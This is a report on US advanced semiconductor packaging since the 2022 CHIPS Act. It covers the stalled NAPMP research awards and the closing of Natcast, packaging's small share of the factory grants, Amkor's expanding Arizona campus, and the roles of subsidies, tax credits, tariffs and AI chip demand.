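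CSET's submission probably came before the report. It answered the Department of Commerce's *Incentives, Infrastructure, and Research and Development Needs To Support a Strong Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2022), a request for information dated 24 January, with replies due by 25 March. CSET published VerWey's report in June. If CSET met the deadline, the finished report cannot have shaped the submission, although VerWey may already have been working on the report and may have contributed to the submission. Both documents came from the same research centre within a few months of each other, so their agreement adds little independent support.

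## What has the United States funded and built since 2022?

In August 2022, the CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for semiconductor plants and $11 billion for research, and packaging qualified for both. Four years later, Commerce had cancelled or stalled most of its packaging research. Its factory grants had fared better, but the country's largest new packaging project was growing mainly because customers had promised it work and money.

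### Packaging research

In November 2023, Commerce published a plan to spend about $3 billion on the NAPMP, which the 2021 law placed under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program* lists problems for researchers to solve, such as how to remove heat from tightly packed chips and how to check connections too small to inspect by eye.

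The Commerce Department made its main awards in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. NIST announced $1.4 billion, a little under half of the planned budget. Three recipients would get $100 million each, mostly for new kinds of substrate. Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, would work on glass-core substrates. Applied Materials, a Californian equipment maker, would develop silicon-core substrates, which NIST hoped would lead to more energy-efficient AI systems. Both kinds stay flatter than ordinary substrates when they heat up, which matters more as packages get larger. Arizona State University would work on fan-out packaging.

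The other $1.1 billion was for a pilot plant at the university's research park in Tempe, where companies could try new packaging methods before installing them in a factory. Natcast, a non-profit that Biden officials had set up to run the national semiconductor technology centre, was to operate the plant. Natcast's funding for the centre's other work was $6.3 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive, which brought its total to $7.4 billion. The plant would have opened in 2028, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Facility Threatened as Commerce Department Pulls $7.4B in CHIPS Funding*.

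In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, declared Natcast's agreement void. The Department of Commerce argued that Biden officials had broken the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars the government from setting up a corporation to act for an agency unless a law specifically allows it. Lutnick also objected, in the department's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025), that the agreement required the department to pay Natcast every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones.

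Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, reported that the Justice Department had informally advised Biden officials that the plan was legal, but later called that advice flawed. Five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen Natcast for the government told Zhang that its work had been running late since the start of the Trump administration because Commerce's leaders withheld approvals. All five were anonymous and had a stake in the project, but their account fits what happened to other packaging awards.

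Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. The Tempe plant did not go ahead, although Natcast had already paid a large team to design it. In a letter published by Rep. Andy Biggs's office, members of Congress from Arizona asked the Commerce Department to reaffirm the state as the site.

The three $100 million awards were separate from Natcast's agreement, but they stalled too. Commerce began to reconsider them in May 2025, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. One recipient had received about $11.3 million for work up to April 2025. It kept meeting milestones without further payment, then stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything on it. As of 15 July 2026, Commerce had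 paid nothing on the third award and had not decided whether to keep, change or cancel the two remaining awards.

The recipients had received less than 4% of their $300 million. Closing Natcast cost a further $64.1 million in payments to third parties for leases and other expenses. In August 2026 NIST's web page still listed all three awards as finalised. GAO recommended that Commerce either go ahead with the two surviving awards or produce another plan for the NAPMP. Commerce agreed and said it was talking to the recipients.

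Commerce's new approach relies mainly on one open call for research proposals, published in September 2025. Zhang reports that NIST staff compared it to venture capital and urged applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return. The call does not say that it funds the NAPMP, and none of the next three research awards, worth $900 million, was for packaging.

Some funding for packaging may now follow. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million, in return for minority stakes. Multibeam would receive up to $140 million for technology to stack and connect chips, Thintronics up to $50 million for insulating materials used in packages, and GlobalFoundries up to $300 million to place optical links beside AI processors, which is partly a packaging problem. These are not final awards, and even if Commerce approves all three in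 full, the $490 million would be about a third of the January 2025 total. The money would also go to companies developing their own technology, so smaller firms would still lack a shared pilot plant.

### Packaging's share of the factory money

The Commerce Department opened applications for manufacturing funding in February 2023, and packaging plants were eligible from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025, for 40 projects at 19 companies.

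Three companies won support for projects mainly concerned with packaging. Amkor received up to $407 million for a plant in Peoria, Arizona. SK Hynix received $458 million and a $500 million loan for a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that would package stacked memory for AI chips. Absolics received up to $75 million for a factory in Covington, Georgia, which NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* describes as a 120,000-square-foot facility for packaging substrates. Their share of the total, in millions of dollars, was:

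(407 + 958 + 75) / 36,200 = 1,440 / 36,200 ≈ 4%

Without the loans, it was about 3%.

The 4% is a lower bound because some awards to chipmakers also cover packaging. GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) lists eight projects that involve assembly, testing or packaging. Besides Amkor's and SK Hynix's, the largest are Intel's in New Mexico ($500 million) and GlobalFoundries' in New York ($495 million). Together the eight received about $2.5 billion, or 7% of all awards and loans. That figure probably overstates packaging's share, because six of the eight projects also support chipmaking and GAO does not split the money between the two. The 7% also excludes Absolics, which GAO classes as a chipmaking project, but adding its $75 million would barely change the share.

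Commerce awarded far more for front-end fabrication than for packaging. It awarded $2.9 billion for a single TSMC fab in Phoenix, more than for all eight packaging projects combined. TSMC's awards and loans for three Arizona fabs totaled $11.6 billion. GAO's list of packaging projects includes none of the three, although TSMC packages most of the world's AI accelerators.

Only one of the nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 was for packaging. It was a $3 million award to Powerex for power chips in Pennsylvania. By then the department had awarded 89% of its direct funding, which left about $3.8 billion. Its remaining call for applications covered materials and equipment, so a substrate maker might have qualified but an ordinary packaging plant would not. Commerce planned to stop taking initial proposals on 1 November 2026.

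### Amkor's campus in Arizona

Amkor's plan changed considerably after it won a CHIPS grant. In November 2023, it announced a $2 billion plant in Peoria. The $407 million award would have paid for about a fifth of that plant, above the 14% median for CHIPS projects.

Amkor then moved the project to another site in Peoria, and the expected start of production slipped from 2027 to 2028. The Congressional Research Service notes that one press report linked the move partly to residents' fears that industrial chemicals would pass through the water treatment system and reach farms and the town's groundwater, while the city cited market demand and a larger project. Both explanations may be true, since a bigger plant would need more land and produce more wastewater.

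Amkor expanded the project in October 2025, raising its planned investment to $7 billion. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) describes the deal as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor. A framework sets the terms for future business, so it is weaker evidence of demand than a firm order.

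Nvidia made a firmer commitment the next month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* that Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the United States. That is more than three and a half times Amkor's federal award, though Nvidia expects packaging services in return. The advance payment is especially useful because Commerce pays only after a company proves that it has reached a milestone, so the company has to find the money first.

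In September 2026 Amkor raised the total again, to about $12 billion. It said customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle. The first phase will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, the filtered space where packaging equipment runs, and the second will add 60,000. Amkor plans to start building the second phase in late 2027 and finish it by the end of 2029.

If Amkor's award stays at $407 million, it will cover about 3% of the cost. Lutnick told a Senate committee in June 2025 that 4% or less was a more appropriate share than some companies had received. Amkor's share fell below 4% without any cut to its grant because the company is spending more of its own and its customers' money.

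Amkor says its planned campus will be the first US site where an OSAT does advanced packaging in high volume, but production there won't start before 2028. The company warns investors that it may not build the campus on schedule, at the expected cost or at all.

### Which plants are running?

Among the main projects for packaging processors and AI memory, only Intel's has moved beyond construction or planning.

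| Plant | Packaging work | CHIPS award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | High-volume advanced packaging | $500 million | Opened January 2024 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, first phase | High-volume advanced packaging for AI and other computing | $407 million | Production planned for 2028 |
| Amkor, Peoria, second phase | Expansion of the same campus | None announced | Completion planned by end of 2029 |
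| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacked memory for AI | $958 million, including a loan | In 2024, planned production for late 2028 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | Two advanced packaging plants | None listed for packaging | Announced March 2025 |

Federal records contain little information about how much Intel's plant can package. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in exchange for CHIPS money, and Commerce removed Intel's remaining milestones. The department then counted all six of Intel's projects as complete because the company had spent enough on eligible costs. One of them, the Ohio fab, was still under construction in June 2026. Commerce's "complete" label therefore doesn't mean that a plant is finished or has reached a given level of output.

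TSMC's Arizona fabs are further along than its packaging plants. The Commerce Department certified the first fab as complete in June 2025, and it makes processor dies for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. But James (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, that crucial packaging steps for these dies still took place in Taiwan. The first phase of Amkor's project could give TSMC a local alternative from 2028, even if TSMC's own packaging plants take longer.

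An AI accelerator packaged in Arizona would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix's Indiana plant could stack and package HBM in the United States, but the company makes its memory dies in Asia. A blockade or war that stopped shipments of those dies would leave the plant without its main input.

Commerce estimates that its awards will raise the US share of leading-edge logic chipmaking from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. GAO reports no matching estimate for packaging. Amkor is scheduled to complete its second phase just before 2030, so a delay of a year or two could mean US fabs still send many of their most advanced chips to Asia for packaging.

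Forecasts of the US packaging share also need a reliable starting point, but existing estimates are hard to reconcile. GAO repeats an estimate that the United States had about a quarter of the world's advanced packaging in 2020, while VerWey puts the US share of all packaging at 3%. If advanced methods handled 28% of wafers that year, as estimates cited by CSIS suggest, a quarter of those wafers would be 7% of the total, more than twice VerWey's figure. The GAO figure may include plants that US companies own abroad, or measure value instead of volume.

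### What drove the investment?

Grants influenced when companies acted. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies by June 2021, more than a year before Congress approved the money. Samsung and TSMC later delayed fabs while they waited for their awards. Amkor's first plan probably depended more on public money than its later ones, because the grant covered a fifth of the cost and Amkor's margins were thin. Grants do not explain why the project then grew sixfold, since Amkor announced no increase in its award.

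The tax credit was worth more. On a $2 billion plant, a 25% credit would return up to $500 million, and the 35% rate that Congress set in 2025 would return up to $700 million. Amkor announced its $7 billion plan a few months after the increase. But the credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Amkor expects to start its second phase a year later. Amkor will have to build that phase without the credit unless Congress extends it or the phase counts as part of a project already under way.

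In a speech to Congress on 4 March 2025, President Trump called for an end to the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs gave companies a better reason to build in the United States. TSMC had announced its two Arizona packaging plants at the White House the day before, so the threat of tariffs may have affected that decision. A tariff could favour US packaging in particular if it applied to American-made dies that were packaged in Asia and shipped back as finished chips. When Amkor announced its second phase, it cited customer commitments and did not mention tariffs.

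Demand for AI chips best explains the project's growth. In 2023 Sikorski found that most US customers were not asking OSATs to produce in the country. In 2026 Nvidia was paying $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing there. Fab schedules also followed demand. TSMC reportedly brought forward production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited AI customers. Intel, which was short of customers, pushed back the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030.

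The new capacity is in Arizona partly because TSMC's fabs are there, and a nearby plant can package their dies without shipping them across the Pacific. Demand alone does not explain the location, because Nvidia could have paid for more packaging in Asia. Commerce supported the fabs with far more money than it gave to packaging, and some of that spending may have helped packaging indirectly by giving Amkor a large potential customer in the same metropolitan area.
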